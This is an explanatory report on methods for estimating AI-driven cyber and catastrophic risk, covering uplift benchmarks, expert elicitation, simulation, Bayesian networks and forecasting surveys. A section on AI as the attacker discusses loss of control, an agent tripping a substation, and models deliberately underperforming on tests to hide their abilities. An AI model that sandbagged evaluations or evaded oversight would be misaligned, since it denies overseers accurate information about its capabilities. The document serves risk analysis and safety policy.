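*Uplift* is how much an attacker's access to AI increases a risk or one of its factors. To estimate it, the researchers used two benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. Cybench has 40 tasks from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 weaknesses found in real software. The researchers ordered the tasks by difficulty and picked five from each benchmark. For each task, they asked experts what a given risk factor would be if attackers had full use of an AI model and that task were the hardest it could reliably do.

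The answers form a curve from test score to risk factor, which analysts can reuse when a new model comes out. The cyber study reports results at two points on the curve. The lower point is the best performance as of October 2025, when one model could do 55% of the Cybench tasks and another could do 12.5% of the BountyBench tasks. The higher point is a hypothetical model that can do every task. AI models have improved a great deal since then, so the higher point may now be more relevant.

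The experts followed the IDEA procedure (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). Each expert first worked alone and gave four numbers for every question: a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two values. The experts then discussed their reasoning and revised their numbers privately, and the researchers combined the results. The researchers had approached 43 specialists, of whom nine agreed to take part. Each had to make and then reconsider 50 sets of estimates for a single scenario, one for each combination of ten factors and five levels of difficulty.

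Recruiting enough experts for all nine scenarios was not feasible, so the human panel covered only ransomware against small and medium-sized firms. For the other eight, the researchers asked an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five different security specialists, and one human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

### Beta distributions and Monte Carlo simulation

The next step is to turn each expert's numbers into a curve that shows how plausible the expert finds every possible value. For probabilities, the researchers use the Beta distribution, which covers only values between 0 and 1. Two numbers, α and β, set its shape, and the height of the curve at a probability *p* is proportional to

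p^(α−1) × (1−p)^(β−1)

When α and β are both above 1, the curve peaks at its mode, (α−1)/(α+β−2), and its mean is α/(α+β). Suppose two experts both give 10% as their best guess for an attack's chance of success, but one is unsure (α = 3, β = 19) and the other is confident (α = 21, β = 181). Both curves peak at 10%, but the unsure expert's mean is 13.6% and the confident expert's is 10.4%. Uncertainty raises the mean here because the chance of success can be far above 10% but can't be below zero. A less certain expert can therefore add more to the expected loss without giving a higher best guess.

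Amounts of money and numbers of attackers can exceed 1, so the researchers model them with a PERT distribution, which is a Beta distribution rescaled to a chosen range. An analyst sets a minimum *a*, a most likely value *m* and a maximum *b*, and the mean is (*a* + 4*m* + *b*)/6.

Multiplying several such curves by hand is impractical, so analysts use a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws one value at random from each curve and multiplies them to get a yearly loss. One draw might give three attempts, a 10% chance of success and $40 million in damage, for a loss of $12 million. The next might give six attempts, a 25% chance and $80 million, for a loss of $120 million. After thousands of draws, the analyst can work out the average loss and how often the loss exceeds any chosen figure. In the cyber study, each draw takes all its values from one expert, so a pessimist's high estimate of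 the success rate is combined with the same pessimist's high estimate of the number of attackers.

The spread in the output comes entirely from uncertainty about the factors and excludes random variation from year to year. If 5% of draws exceed $1 billion, the experts see a 5% chance that the *average* annual loss exceeds $1 billion. Readers could easily mistake this for a prediction that losses will exceed $1 billion one year in twenty.

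### What the cyber study found

The table shows how AI at the level of October 2025 changed the expected loss in each scenario.

| Attacker | Attack | Expected loss with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Amateur | Email fraud against small firms | Higher, by the largest multiple |
| One to three criminals | Data theft and extortion | Higher |
| One to three criminals | Theft and sale of login details | Higher |
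| Criminal group | Overloading of online services | Higher |
| Criminal group | Ransomware, small and medium-sized firms | Higher |
| Criminal group | Ransomware, large firms | Lower |
| Highly capable group | Sabotage of small infrastructure | Higher |
| Highly capable group | Sabotage of large infrastructure | Higher |
| Leading national agency | Espionage | Lower |

None of the four factors drove the increases in every case. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest influence, partly because attackers who make more attempts are more likely to get caught. AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones, or strong ones more than weak. For attacks on large infrastructure, the AI estimators judged that models of October 2025 could give little help with the hardest parts, but that a model able to do every benchmark task could probably help with them.

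These results do not show that AI makes espionage or ransomware against large firms less dangerous. Murray and colleagues give two explanations. The AI estimators thought that current tools might hinder a skilled attacker, which is possible. They also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which can lower the mean even if their opinion of the attack is unchanged. For example, if the baseline for recovery costs runs from $0.3 million to $1.5 million, with $0.65 million most likely, the PERT mean is $0.73 million. If an estimator keeps the same most likely value but narrows the range to between $0.5 million and $0.8 million, the mean falls to $0.65 million. If all four factors shrank in the same proportion, the expected loss would fall by 38%.

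Even where the direction is plausible, the size is very uncertain. For ransomware attacks that use October 2025 AI against small and medium-sized firms, the middle 90% of simulated losses ran from about $9 million to $1.7 billion a year. Those figures came from the AI estimators, while the human experts expected much larger increases in the total, in some cases more than tenfold. The researchers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions and suggest that comparisons between scenarios or factors may be more useful.

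The study also provides little information about catastrophes, because it estimates average losses from many incidents, most of them small. The baseline of $102 million consists of about 128 successful attacks a year at $0.8 million each, and ten times as many would still include none that met California's $1 billion threshold. The researchers acknowledge that asking experts about averages probably underestimates rare, extreme losses, and recommend modelling those separately.

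### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. Without AI, an electricity company faces two serious attempted cyberattacks a year. Each has a 10% chance of success and would cost $50 million if it succeeded. With AI, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the cost all increase.

| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 2 | 4 | 2 times |
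| Chance of success | 0.10 | 0.15 | 1.5 times |
| Damage per success | $50 million | $60 million | 1.2 times |
| Expected yearly loss | $10 million | $36 million | 3.6 times |

The uplift is $26 million a year, or a factor of 3.6 (2 × 1.5 × 1.2). Because these factors multiply, analysts can divide the increase among them by comparing their logarithms, which add up. The logarithm of 2 is 54% of the logarithm of 3.6, so the extra attempts account for 54% of the increase. The higher success rate accounts for 32% and the greater damage for 14%. The cyber study divides its results in this way.

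Halving any one of the three factors would halve the expected loss, from $36 million to $18 million. The best factor to target is therefore the one that costs least to reduce, which may not be the number of attempts, even though that grew most. An electricity company can probably do little about how many people attack it, but it can improve its security and keep spare equipment.

If the company could cancel AI's effect on only one factor, returning attempts to two a year would reduce the loss most, to $18 million. Returning the chance of success to 10% would reduce it to $24 million, and returning the damage to $50 million would reduce it to $30 million. These figures could help an AI company decide which kinds of assistance to block.

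The three ways of halving the expected loss also leave different risks. With four independent attempts, the company has a 48% chance of suffering at least one successful attack in the year. Halving the attempts cuts this to 28%, and halving the chance of success cuts it to 27%, but each successful attack still costs $60 million. Halving the damage leaves the chance of a successful attack at 48% but reduces the cost of each one to $30 million. A company that could survive a $30 million loss but not a $60 million one should prefer the last option.

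### A network for judging whether a limit is crossed

A regulator may only need to know whether a model takes the risk past an agreed limit, rather than the expected loss. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the limits that AI companies had set for themselves. Most depended on words such as "meaningful" or "significant", and treated a model as either over the limit or safe. A few used numbers. The AI company Magic used a tenfold fall in the cost of certain attacks, and OpenAI proposed a doubling of an operator's productivity but later dropped it.

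Jackson and colleagues propose using a Bayesian network to estimate the probability of being over a limit. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each node is an uncertain variable and each arrow shows that one variable affects the probability of another. The cyber study also uses one, but mainly as a chain that leads to a loss. The network Jackson and colleagues propose includes more of the surrounding conditions, such as defences.

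A very small network, again with invented numbers, might have two causes: whether a new AI model has expert-level ability and whether defences are strong or weak.

| Model's ability | Defences | Chance that losses exceed the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | Weak | 50% |
| Expert | Strong | 20% |
| Below expert | Weak | 10% |
| Below expert | Strong | 2% |

Suppose analysts start with a 30% chance that the model is at expert level and a 60% chance that defences are strong. Weighting the four rows gives a 13% chance of exceeding the limit. The model then passes a test that 90% of expert-level models would pass, but only 20% of others. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that it is at expert level rises to

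(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 66%

and the chance of exceeding the limit rises to 23%. If the regulator had decided to delay any model above 20%, it would now act. If it could first make sure that defences were strong, the figure would fall to 14% and the model could go ahead. A plain pass mark on the test could not distinguish between these two situations.

The method can also combine an expert's estimate with data by treating the estimate as if it came from a certain number of observations. For example, if analysts give an estimate of 20% the weight of ten attempts, it counts as two successes in ten. If records then show three successes in thirty real attempts, the combined estimate is five in forty, or 12.5%. The expert's estimate has less influence as more data arrive.

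Large networks are difficult to fill in. A node with ten yes-or-no causes needs 1,024 rows like the four above, and few experts could give sensible answers for all of them. Jackson and colleagues expect researchers to begin with small or medium-sized networks for a few important limits. An ordinary Bayesian network also can't contain a loop, so it can't directly represent attackers and defenders who keep responding to each other. And modelling can't determine where the limit should be, because the 20% in the example is a choice about how much risk people will accept.

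### Bands instead of points

In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) doubt that analysts can justify precise probabilities for events without a history. Their framework sorts likelihood and severity into bands that each span about a factor of ten. Assessors estimate the probability that a dangerous capability exists, that someone will misuse it if it does, and that the misuse will cause harm. If these estimates were 50%, 10% and 2%, their product would be one in a thousand, and the assessors would record the band around that figure.

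The framework is also meant to cover far more than nine hazards. Assessors go through a long list of an AI system's capabilities, its areas of knowledge, its means of acting on the world and the parts of society it could affect. For each item, they ask what harm would become possible if that item alone reached its highest plausible level. They consider harm from dangerous abilities as well as from poor performance on important tasks. Wisakanto and colleagues prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one, and accept that covering so many hazards means examining each in less detail.

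Like the scores in a risk matrix, bands can hide changes that matter. If a band for yearly losses ran from $10 million to $100 million, both columns of the worked example would fall inside it, and the band would not show the 3.6-fold increase between them. But the cyber study's range for ransomware against small and medium-sized firms is more than two such bands wide, so the evidence for most AI hazards probably supports no more precision than bands. Point estimates make more sense for comparing two treatments of the same risk, since an error in the baseline affects both about equally.

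### The weak links

The first doubtful step in estimating losses from an AI model is relying on benchmarks. Competition tasks don't include alert defenders, and a model's success on them doesn't show that criminals would use it. Some of the cyber study's matches between benchmarks and the quantities it estimates are also loose. The researchers link the size of ransom payments to Cybench, which has tasks on encryption, but concede that payments may have little to do with either benchmark they use. They had no benchmark for tricking people, yet email fraud, the scenario with the largest estimated uplift, depends heavily on it. The uplift estimate for email fraud therefore comes mostly from the estimators' general knowledge of AI and very little from the test scores.

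Here too, some factors rise together, which can make a product of averages too low. The cyber study partly accounts for this because the experts estimate every factor for a given level of AI, and each simulated draw uses only one expert's estimates. But Murray and colleagues don't model the link between success and recruitment, although more people will presumably try an attack that works more often. Ten factors have 45 possible pairs, and Jackson and colleagues warn that estimating how each pair moves together may add more uncertainty than it removes. Leaving out these links probably makes the estimate too low.

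The study also leaves out improvements in defence, on the grounds that attackers tend to adopt new tools faster. This omission makes the estimate too high, and nobody knows whether the two errors cancel out.

The baseline without AI will soon be hard to observe. The cyber study took it from data going back two or three years, before many attackers used AI. An analyst who starts now will find AI-assisted attacks in the records. Suppose attackers in the worked example are halfway through adopting AI, and make three attempts a year with a 12.5% success rate and $55 million in damage per success. The expected loss is then $20.6 million a year. An analyst who used this as the baseline would estimate the uplift from full adoption at about 1.7 times instead of the correct 3.6. Jackson and colleagues think researchers may eventually be able to measure uplift only in trials that compare people working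 with and without AI.

An electricity company deciding how much to spend on security needs to know the total risk, and can ignore what the risk would have been without AI. An AI company deciding whether to release a model needs to know the uplift. Jackson and colleagues object to comparing the new model with models already available, because this makes growing danger look normal. If seven successive models each raised the risk by 20%, each increase might seem insignificant, but together they would multiply the risk by 3.6.

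The use of AI models in place of experts is the least tested part of the method. AI and human estimates could be compared in only one scenario, ransomware against small and medium-sized firms. The AI estimates of probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but those of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. The AI model also sometimes estimated that a more capable system would give attackers less uplift. This contradicts its instructions, since a system that can do the harder task can by definition also do the easier one. Jackson and colleagues point out that using AI systems to estimate the danger from AI systems is circular.

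The human panel is also an uncertain standard. Its members differed greatly in how well their stated uncertainty matched how far their estimates were from the group's, and one gave a figure for AI-assisted attackers that was a third of the baseline without AI. Even if the nine people agreed with a language model that has processed similar material, only a comparison with actual events could show whether they were right.

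### What incident records can now check

Incidents in 2026 make some of that comparison possible, and the most promising factor to compare is the frequency of attempts. One of the models by Murray and colleagues predicts that ransomware attacks per group would rise substantially from a baseline of 200 a year once AI can do every BountyBench task. If AI reached that level and security companies still counted about 200 per group, the prediction would have failed. The FBI's December 2026 warning fits with a rise in attempts, but reports of the warning don't give the number before and after, so we can't use it to tell a 20% rise from a fourfold one.

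One case suggests that the baseline for attackers' productivity may already be out of date. Jackson and colleagues describe a criminal with limited skills who used an AI coding agent in early 2025 to extort 17 organisations in a month. In the ransomware baseline, a group of ten people achieves about 13 successes in a year. One example can't establish a new average, because the crimes were not identical and investigators publicise striking cases. A larger sample could show whether the number of successful attacks per attacker has risen.

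To assess an attack's chance of success, analysts need to know about failures and partial successes. Under the cyber study's infrastructure scenarios, the attack on Monterrey's water company would count as a failure unless the hackers got beyond its office systems and disrupted the equipment. With a register of how far each attack got, analysts could test the estimates for each stage separately. Most records don't allow this, and the usual databases of software weaknesses don't record whether AI was involved.

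The modest damage to utilities as of August 2026 is some evidence against a large increase in the damage a typical attack causes, but it is much weaker evidence about rare disasters. Even if AI had raised the chance of a catastrophic attack to 5% a year, 95% of years would still pass without one.

Even with good counts, analysts could not tell how much of a change was due to AI, because attackers' tools, defences, ransom prices and police activity are all changing at once. Murray and colleagues suggest publishing predictions before the results of controlled trials are known, which would at least stop analysts from adjusting their models to fit the results.

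### When the AI is the attacker

So far the attacker has been a person using an AI tool. In a loss of control, an AI system acts against human intentions and people can no longer correct or stop it. Murray and colleagues believe their method would extend to such cases, because these also involve an actor, a sequence of steps and measurable harm. They note that these cases have no baseline in the usual sense. Removing AI from the scenario also removes the attacker, so all of the risk is uplift.

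A deeper difficulty with the formula is that a vulnerability may also produce the threat. In the earlier example of an AI security-testing agent that trips a live substation, no outsider wanted to harm the grid. The Federation of American Scientists argues that in cases like this the threat comes from weak oversight, which an analyst would normally list as a vulnerability. Poor oversight of an AI system can allow harmful behaviour to develop unnoticed and then fail to stop it, whereas poor network security may attract criminals but doesn't create them.

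Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system under weak oversight has a 10% chance of attempting something seriously harmful, and that an attempt has a 50% chance of succeeding. The chance of harm is then 5%. Under strong oversight, developers find and correct most problems early, so the chance of an attempt falls to 1% and the chance that it succeeds falls to 5%. The chance of harm is then 0.05%, a hundred times lower. An analyst who treated the threat as fixed at 10%, as if the system were a foreign enemy, would conclude that better oversight reduces the risk only tenfold.

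The analyst can correct the calculation by multiplying the two probabilities within each level of oversight, as in the earlier example of the mild and severe worlds. But separate experts can then no longer assess threat and vulnerability independently, and analysts have no population of past attackers from which to estimate either.

Counting attackers also becomes difficult. A thousand criminals make more or less independent decisions, while a thousand copies of one AI model share the same flaws. If each copy independently had a one in a thousand chance of attempting harm, the chance that at least one did would be 63%. If instead the model had a one in a thousand chance of having a flaw that made every copy attempt harm, the chance of any attempt would be only 0.1%, but all thousand copies would make the attempt at once. The expected number of attempts is one in both cases.

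The test scores at the start of the method become less trustworthy too. A criminal can't affect an AI model's benchmark score, but a model working against its developers might deliberately do badly. Murray and colleagues warn that if tests understate what a model can do, for this or any other reason, every estimate would be biased downwards. They expect that the probability of this happening would matter more than any other number if analysts included it in their risk models.

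## Deciding whether the evidence supports a probability

The cyber estimates in the last section rest on police records, insurers' data and a known sequence of attack stages. Most other AI catastrophes lack comparable evidence, so an analyst must first decide whether to give a probability at all.

The US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 requires the Department of Homeland Security and FEMA to coordinate an assessment of threats to human civilisation over the next 30 years. They commissioned the work from RAND. In *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) assessed six hazards. They gave probabilities for some of them but declined to give one for AI.

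| Hazard | Likelihood | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Large asteroid or comet, about 3 km across | About once every 10 million years | Geological record and observations of the sky |
| Supereruption of a volcano | 6.7 in 100,000 each year | Geological record, possibly incomplete |
| Global warming of more than 4°C | Less than 1% | Good for the near term, weaker for later decades |
| Nuclear war this century | Published estimates from negligible to over 80% | Direct effects well understood, indirect effects less so |
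| Severe pandemic | No figure | Strong for natural outbreaks, weak for engineered ones |
| AI | "Deeply uncertain" | Little data and little rigorous modelling |

The probabilities in the first two rows can be meaningfully compared. Over 30 years, the chance of a supereruption is about 0.2% and the chance of a large impact is about three in a million, so the eruption is about 670 times as likely.

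Even the supereruption rate can't be estimated just by counting known eruptions. Geologists have identified 47 supereruptions, mostly from the past 50 million years, or roughly one every million years. The rate in the table is about 70 times higher. Erosion and burial destroy or hide old deposits, so the count is a minimum, and any estimate has to allow for missing eruptions.

The probability of nuclear war is harder to estimate because it depends on people's decisions. The mathematician Martin Hellman put the chance of a large-scale war at around 1% a year, within a range of 0.3% to 3%. If the yearly chance stays constant, 1% a year implies about a 54% chance of war by 2100, and the range implies a chance between about 21% and 90%. Small differences in the yearly estimate therefore lead to very different estimates for the whole period.

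Willis and colleagues say that the likelihood of an AI catastrophe depends on human decisions about safety and use, among many other things. They see AI mainly as something that worsens existing dangers such as nuclear war and pandemics, since software has no physical effect of its own. On that view, calculating the probability of an AI-related nuclear catastrophe would require estimates of the nuclear risk and of how much AI changes it, and no confident estimate of either is available.

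### Why RAND did not centre on probabilities

One reason Willis and colleagues don't make probabilities their main result is that the evidence is thin. AI catastrophes are new, supereruptions are rare and happened long ago, and scientists poorly understand some of the processes behind extreme climate change. The team doubts that structured questioning of experts would help much with very new or poorly understood risks, and would have low confidence in estimates from any source.

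Their other reason is that the six hazards arise from very different processes and have very different kinds of evidence. They argue that comparing the hazards mainly by probability would "submerge more information than it would reveal."

The argument about thin evidence is sound for a figure such as the chance that AI kills a billion people by 2050. The argument about different processes is weaker, because a common unit is most useful when the things being compared are different. A government has to divide its budget between asteroids and AI even if they have nothing in common. Willis and colleagues instead compare hazards by how widely the harm would spread and how good the evidence is. An agency can use this comparison to decide whether to write a response plan or fund more research, but not to decide which hazard should get additional money.

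### The storyline approach

Willis and colleagues asked the same questions about each hazard instead of assigning probabilities. They asked what processes could produce a catastrophe and by what routes, what the consequences would be, how uncertain each part is, how the risk might change in the next decade, and what people could do about it. This is a *storyline approach*, in which analysts organise the assessment around how an event would unfold and the evidence for each step, without giving an overall probability.

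For example, in one of the assessment's AI scenarios, an AI system that advises military commanders wrongly reports an incoming nuclear strike, and a leader orders retaliation. An analyst might break this scenario down as follows, with illustrative confidence ratings.

| Step | Evidence | Confidence that the step is understood | Where to intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system misreads unfamiliar data | Many documented failures of this kind in other settings | High | Test on unusual inputs |
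| Staff accept the warning | Studies of overreliance on automation in aviation and medicine | Medium | Require a check against separate sensors |
| A leader orders a launch within minutes | Very few real cases | Low | Give leaders more time to decide |

Multiplying three guesses would hide that nearly all the doubt concerns the leader. The table shows where the doubt lies and where to spend money, since better testing would be worthwhile whatever the leader would do. Willis and colleagues add that officials can use such storylines to stress-test their plans, and that people find events easier to think about than probabilities.

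The assessment sorts consequences into four categories. *Mortality* is a rough count of deaths, from "millions or fewer" up to billions. *Ecosystem instability* is damage to the natural systems people depend on. *Societal instability* is disruption to economies and governments. *Reduced human capability* includes poor health and less control over one's surroundings. For the last three, analysts consider how intense, widespread and long-lasting the harm would be. These three matter for AI because a system that took important decisions away from people could do lasting damage without killing many of them.

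Willis and colleagues also state how well they understand what would follow a disaster. They have high confidence that extinction would be permanent and that humanity can recover from events short of a catastrophe. Their confidence is medium for recovery from a catastrophe, because there are some historical examples, and low for most routes to the collapse of civilisation. They warn that low confidence means their understanding could easily change, not that the probability is low.

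This warning applies to the AI chapter, which finds "no compelling evidence" that an AI takeover could occur within 30 years. Readers could easily misread this as a finding that a takeover is improbable. The chapter dates from 2024 and uses GPT-4 as an example of an advanced system, so its view of what AI can do is out of date. Its point about the lack of data on catastrophes is less dated.

The researchers judged likelihood even though they gave no numbers. They call a launch caused directly by a badly designed AI system the least likely nuclear scenario, and think AI is much more likely to lead people to escalate by mistake. They also list AI risk as increasing over the next decade, but say elsewhere that they can't determine the change with any confidence. A rough number, or even a word from an agreed scale, would have exposed this inconsistency.

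For AI, the storyline approach also stopped before response and recovery, which Willis and colleagues treat as "not applicable" because the routes to disaster are so unclear. Yet in their own example of a severe solar storm, they recommend stockpiling food and spare transformers. These would be equally useful if an AI system had damaged the grid, and buying them doesn't require knowing exactly how the damage would happen.

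### Two uses of "epistemic"

Most authors use *aleatory* for randomness and *epistemic* for ignorance. The RAND assessment by Willis and colleagues instead uses *aleatory* for uncertainty about things that people know or could find out, and *epistemic* for uncertainty about things that nobody can know. Comparisons with other work need to account for this difference.

Most specialists would call uncertainty about the die's three hidden faces epistemic, because the player lacks information. Under the RAND definition it is aleatory, because the player could turn the die over. Uncertainty about an asteroid's orbit is also usually called epistemic, but it is aleatory in the RAND assessment because astronomers can measure the orbit. Most specialists would therefore read "the uncertainty is mostly epistemic" as a reason to do more research, but in the RAND assessment it means something close to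 "research won't settle this".

### What experts say when asked for a number

Other researchers have asked experts for probabilities anyway. The table summarises three of the best-known attempts.

| Survey | Respondents | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning survey, 2022 | 559 researchers | Probability that the long-run effect of advanced AI will be "extremely bad", such as human extinction | Median 5% |
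| Forecasting tournament, 2022 | AI experts and skilled forecasters | Probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100 | Median 3% for AI experts, 0.38% for forecasters |
| Delphi study, 2025 | 272 AI risk specialists | Probability of catastrophic harm from each of 24 AI risks within five years | Mean of at least 10% for 18 of the 24 |

These answers can't be averaged because they concern different outcomes over different periods. The 2022 machine learning question has no deadline, and a respondent could count a future as "extremely bad" even if everyone survives in it.

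The Delphi study is the survey by Saeri and colleagues that provided the definition of catastrophe in an earlier section. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can change their answers after seeing one another's reasons. This one ran from September to November 2025, and 214 of the 272 participants completed all three rounds. Participants rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people assessed each risk. For each risk they rated, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic.

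The experts gave estimates for two possible futures. If companies and governments took no additional measures against AI risks, the experts on average gave a 21.5% chance of catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities and 21.0% from AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks. If companies and governments made practical, cost-effective efforts, both figures fell to about 12%, and all 24 risks stayed at 5% or more.

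The published interval for dangerous capabilities, 16.9% to 26.4%, describes uncertainty about the experts' average estimate. A similar panel would probably give a similar average, but the true risk could lie outside that range. Individual experts disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe.

Readers can't combine the 24 risks into one probability either. If 18 catastrophes each had a 10% chance and were independent, the chance of at least one would be 85%, but the categories overlap. An AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons, and the same event might fulfil several forecasts. Saeri and colleagues did not ask about the combined probability, and they warn against inferring that it is high.

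They also describe their figures as summaries of belief, not measured frequencies. That caution is missing from a headline in the project's web summary, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which states that 18 of the 24 risk areas "carry" at least a 10% probability of catastrophe. The summary adds that most risk-governance frameworks would treat such a level as intolerable. This comparison is suggestive at best, because it sets a panel's average opinion against a regulator's limit on measured failures.

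The Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament that brought together AI specialists and "superforecasters", people trained in methods that have worked well for geopolitical questions. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, describe it as the most elaborate exercise of its type. The participants spent several months trying to persuade one another, with money as an incentive, but few changed their minds.

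The middle half of the AI experts gave estimates of extinction from 0.25% to 12%. A quarter of the superforecasters were above 1%, and another quarter were so close to zero that their answers are hard to see on a graph. The two groups also forecast nuclear risks, and their answers, which Willis and colleagues reproduce, show that the gap isn't peculiar to AI:

| Outcome by 2100 | Subject experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
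|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear catastrophe | 8% | 4% | 2 |
| Human extinction from nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% | 7 |
| Human extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% | 8 |

The groups were fairly close on nuclear catastrophe but far apart on extinction, whatever the cause. This suggests that much of their disagreement about AI concerns how to judge an outcome with no precedent, and might persist even if they agreed about what AI systems could do.

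A follow-up study looked for the source of the disagreement. According to Lohn's discussion of the results, the concerned participants were swayed by the precedent of more intelligent species wiping out less intelligent ones, while the sceptics thought that sweeping changes usually happen slowly. The concerned group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps, a difference that no AI benchmark result would settle.

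### AI on a national risk matrix

The UK register leaves AI as a whole off its matrix. Officials could use survey results to place it there, but its position would depend heavily on which survey they chose.

Suppose the register used the Delphi figure of 21% over five years for AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks. The register assesses malicious risks over two years, and if the risk is constant, the two-year figure is about 9%. That falls in the 5% to 25% band, which scores 4 for likelihood. With an impact score of 5, AI would be placed beside a pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen, in one of the worst positions on the chart.

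If they used the forecasting tournament's estimates, AI would move from near the top of the chart to near the bottom. Saeri and colleagues quote the tournament's estimates of an AI catastrophe by 2030 as 0.01% to 0.35%. Most of that range is below 0.2%, which scores 1 for likelihood, and the top of the range scores 2 at most.

Part of the difference comes from the definitions. The tournament defined a catastrophe as about 800 million deaths, while the Delphi study's definition could be met by a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Both would presumably score 5 for impact, so the matrix doesn't show this difference. Both surveys were also about harm to the whole world, while the register is about harm to the UK. If a million deaths were spread evenly across the world's population, about 8,000 would be in the UK.

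Officials would do better to plot specific scenarios, such as an AI-assisted attack on a water company, for which they have some evidence about each factor. If they wanted to include a broader AI risk, a bar across several boxes would represent the evidence better than a single point, and would show that that risk can't yet be ranked against the other entries.

### The case against using these estimates in policy

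Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists who write about the limits of AI prediction, think governments should disregard probabilities of extinction from AI. They argue that a forecaster has only three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic, and that none works here.

One way to support a probability is by induction from similar past events, called a *reference class*. Car insurers, for example, estimate a driver's risk from accidents among similar drivers, and they can disagree about which drivers to compare and still reach similar estimates. Forecasters have compared extinction from AI with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these provides evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

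A forecaster can also deduce the probability from a reliable model, as with asteroids. Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls as size increases, so they can extrapolate to large ones that nobody has seen. They can also use data from nuclear weapons tests to calculate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests. There is no equivalent model for AI, because the outcome depends on technological progress and government.

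The remaining basis for a probability is subjective judgment. The tournament's participants explained their reasoning, but Narayanan and Kapoor found it to be speculation that anyone might offer, with no quantitative models of how powerful AI would lead to disaster.

A forecaster's record is weak evidence of how well they judge very rare events, even though people often trust forecasters because of good records. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of everything. One always reports it, while the other reports anything below 1% as 1%, even a one-in-a-million risk. If they forecast different sets of ordinary events, it would take about 100 million forecasts for the accurate one to have a 95% chance of scoring higher under a common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another.

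This example is weaker evidence than it seems, because the huge numbers arise from the forecasters answering different questions, most of them about events that aren't rare. If both forecasters answered the same questions, all about events with a true probability below 1%, roughly a thousand questions would be enough under the first rule. Researchers could assemble such a set, but its events would be quite unlike the end of humanity, so comparable cases would still be difficult to find.

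Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to study it, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Some scoring rules impose an infinite penalty for giving zero probability to something that happens, which encourages unsure forecasters to give higher estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor say they find the reasons the estimates might be too low less persuasive, and they leave those reasons aside because advocates of restrictions on AI use high estimates to justify them.

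They accept that people can, in principle, put probabilities on unique events, and they support forecasts of nearer milestones, such as AI's effect on jobs. But they object to justifying restrictions with figures that officials can't explain to the people the restrictions burden.

#### What forecasters can say in reply

Forecasters can reply that a government makes a judgment about probability even if it doesn't write one down. Suppose a safety measure costs $2 billion and would halve the chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The measure is worth the money if that chance is above 0.4%. A government that rejects it as not worth the money is acting as if the chance is lower. Publishing an estimate would at least let critics challenge it.

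Uncertainty about the risk is also a problem for both sides of the debate, as one reader of the essay pointed out. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk of extinction. But if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how they can be confident about whether a policy would raise or lower it. They recommend policies that would help even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asked why those policies shouldn't also have to work if the risk is high.

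The two sides disagree about who bears the burden of proof, and better forecasts would not settle that. Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden on anyone who wants to limit people's freedom, while someone who thinks AI companies endanger everyone else would place it on the companies.

Another reader pointed out a problem for both sides, which is that AI risk has no natural "no action" case. Astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids by assuming that nobody tries to deflect one, but people create the risk from AI, and companies already try to make their systems controllable in order to sell them. Saeri and colleagues tried to deal with this in their Delphi study by describing two futures, but they kept the descriptions short and admit that experts may have imagined different policies. A minister therefore can't use the fall from 21% to 12% to predict what any particular law would achieve.

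On balance, Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the existing probability estimates can't support a policy that would make sense at 3% but not at 0.3%. They are less convincing when they treat the estimates as useless. A measure that would be worthwhile at every estimate in the published range can be justified without deciding whose estimate is right.

### Belief and Plausibility

Lohn proposes asking experts for more than one number. His method separates three things that a single probability combines: certainty that a catastrophe will happen (*C*), certainty that it won't (*N*), and ignorance (*I*). The three add up to 1, and he writes them as a triplet, [*C*, *N*, *I*]. From these the analyst can calculate

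Belief = *C*

Plausibility = 1 − *N* = *C* + *I*

Probability = *C* / (*C* + *N*)

Belief measures the evidence for the catastrophe, and Plausibility is one minus the evidence against it. For the die with three hidden faces, the triplet [1/6, 2/6, 3/6] gives the earlier figures of 1/6, 4/6 and 1/3.

The method distinguishes a lack of support for a claim from evidence against it. If a witness who is 80% reliable accuses a man of murder, the jury has 80% Belief in his guilt. The other 20% reflects the possibility that the testimony is worthless, not evidence that he is innocent.

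Two experts can give the same probability for very different reasons. Suppose both say that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 0.25.

| Triplet | Calculation | Probability | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.75) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.003) | 0.25 | 0.001 | 0.997 |

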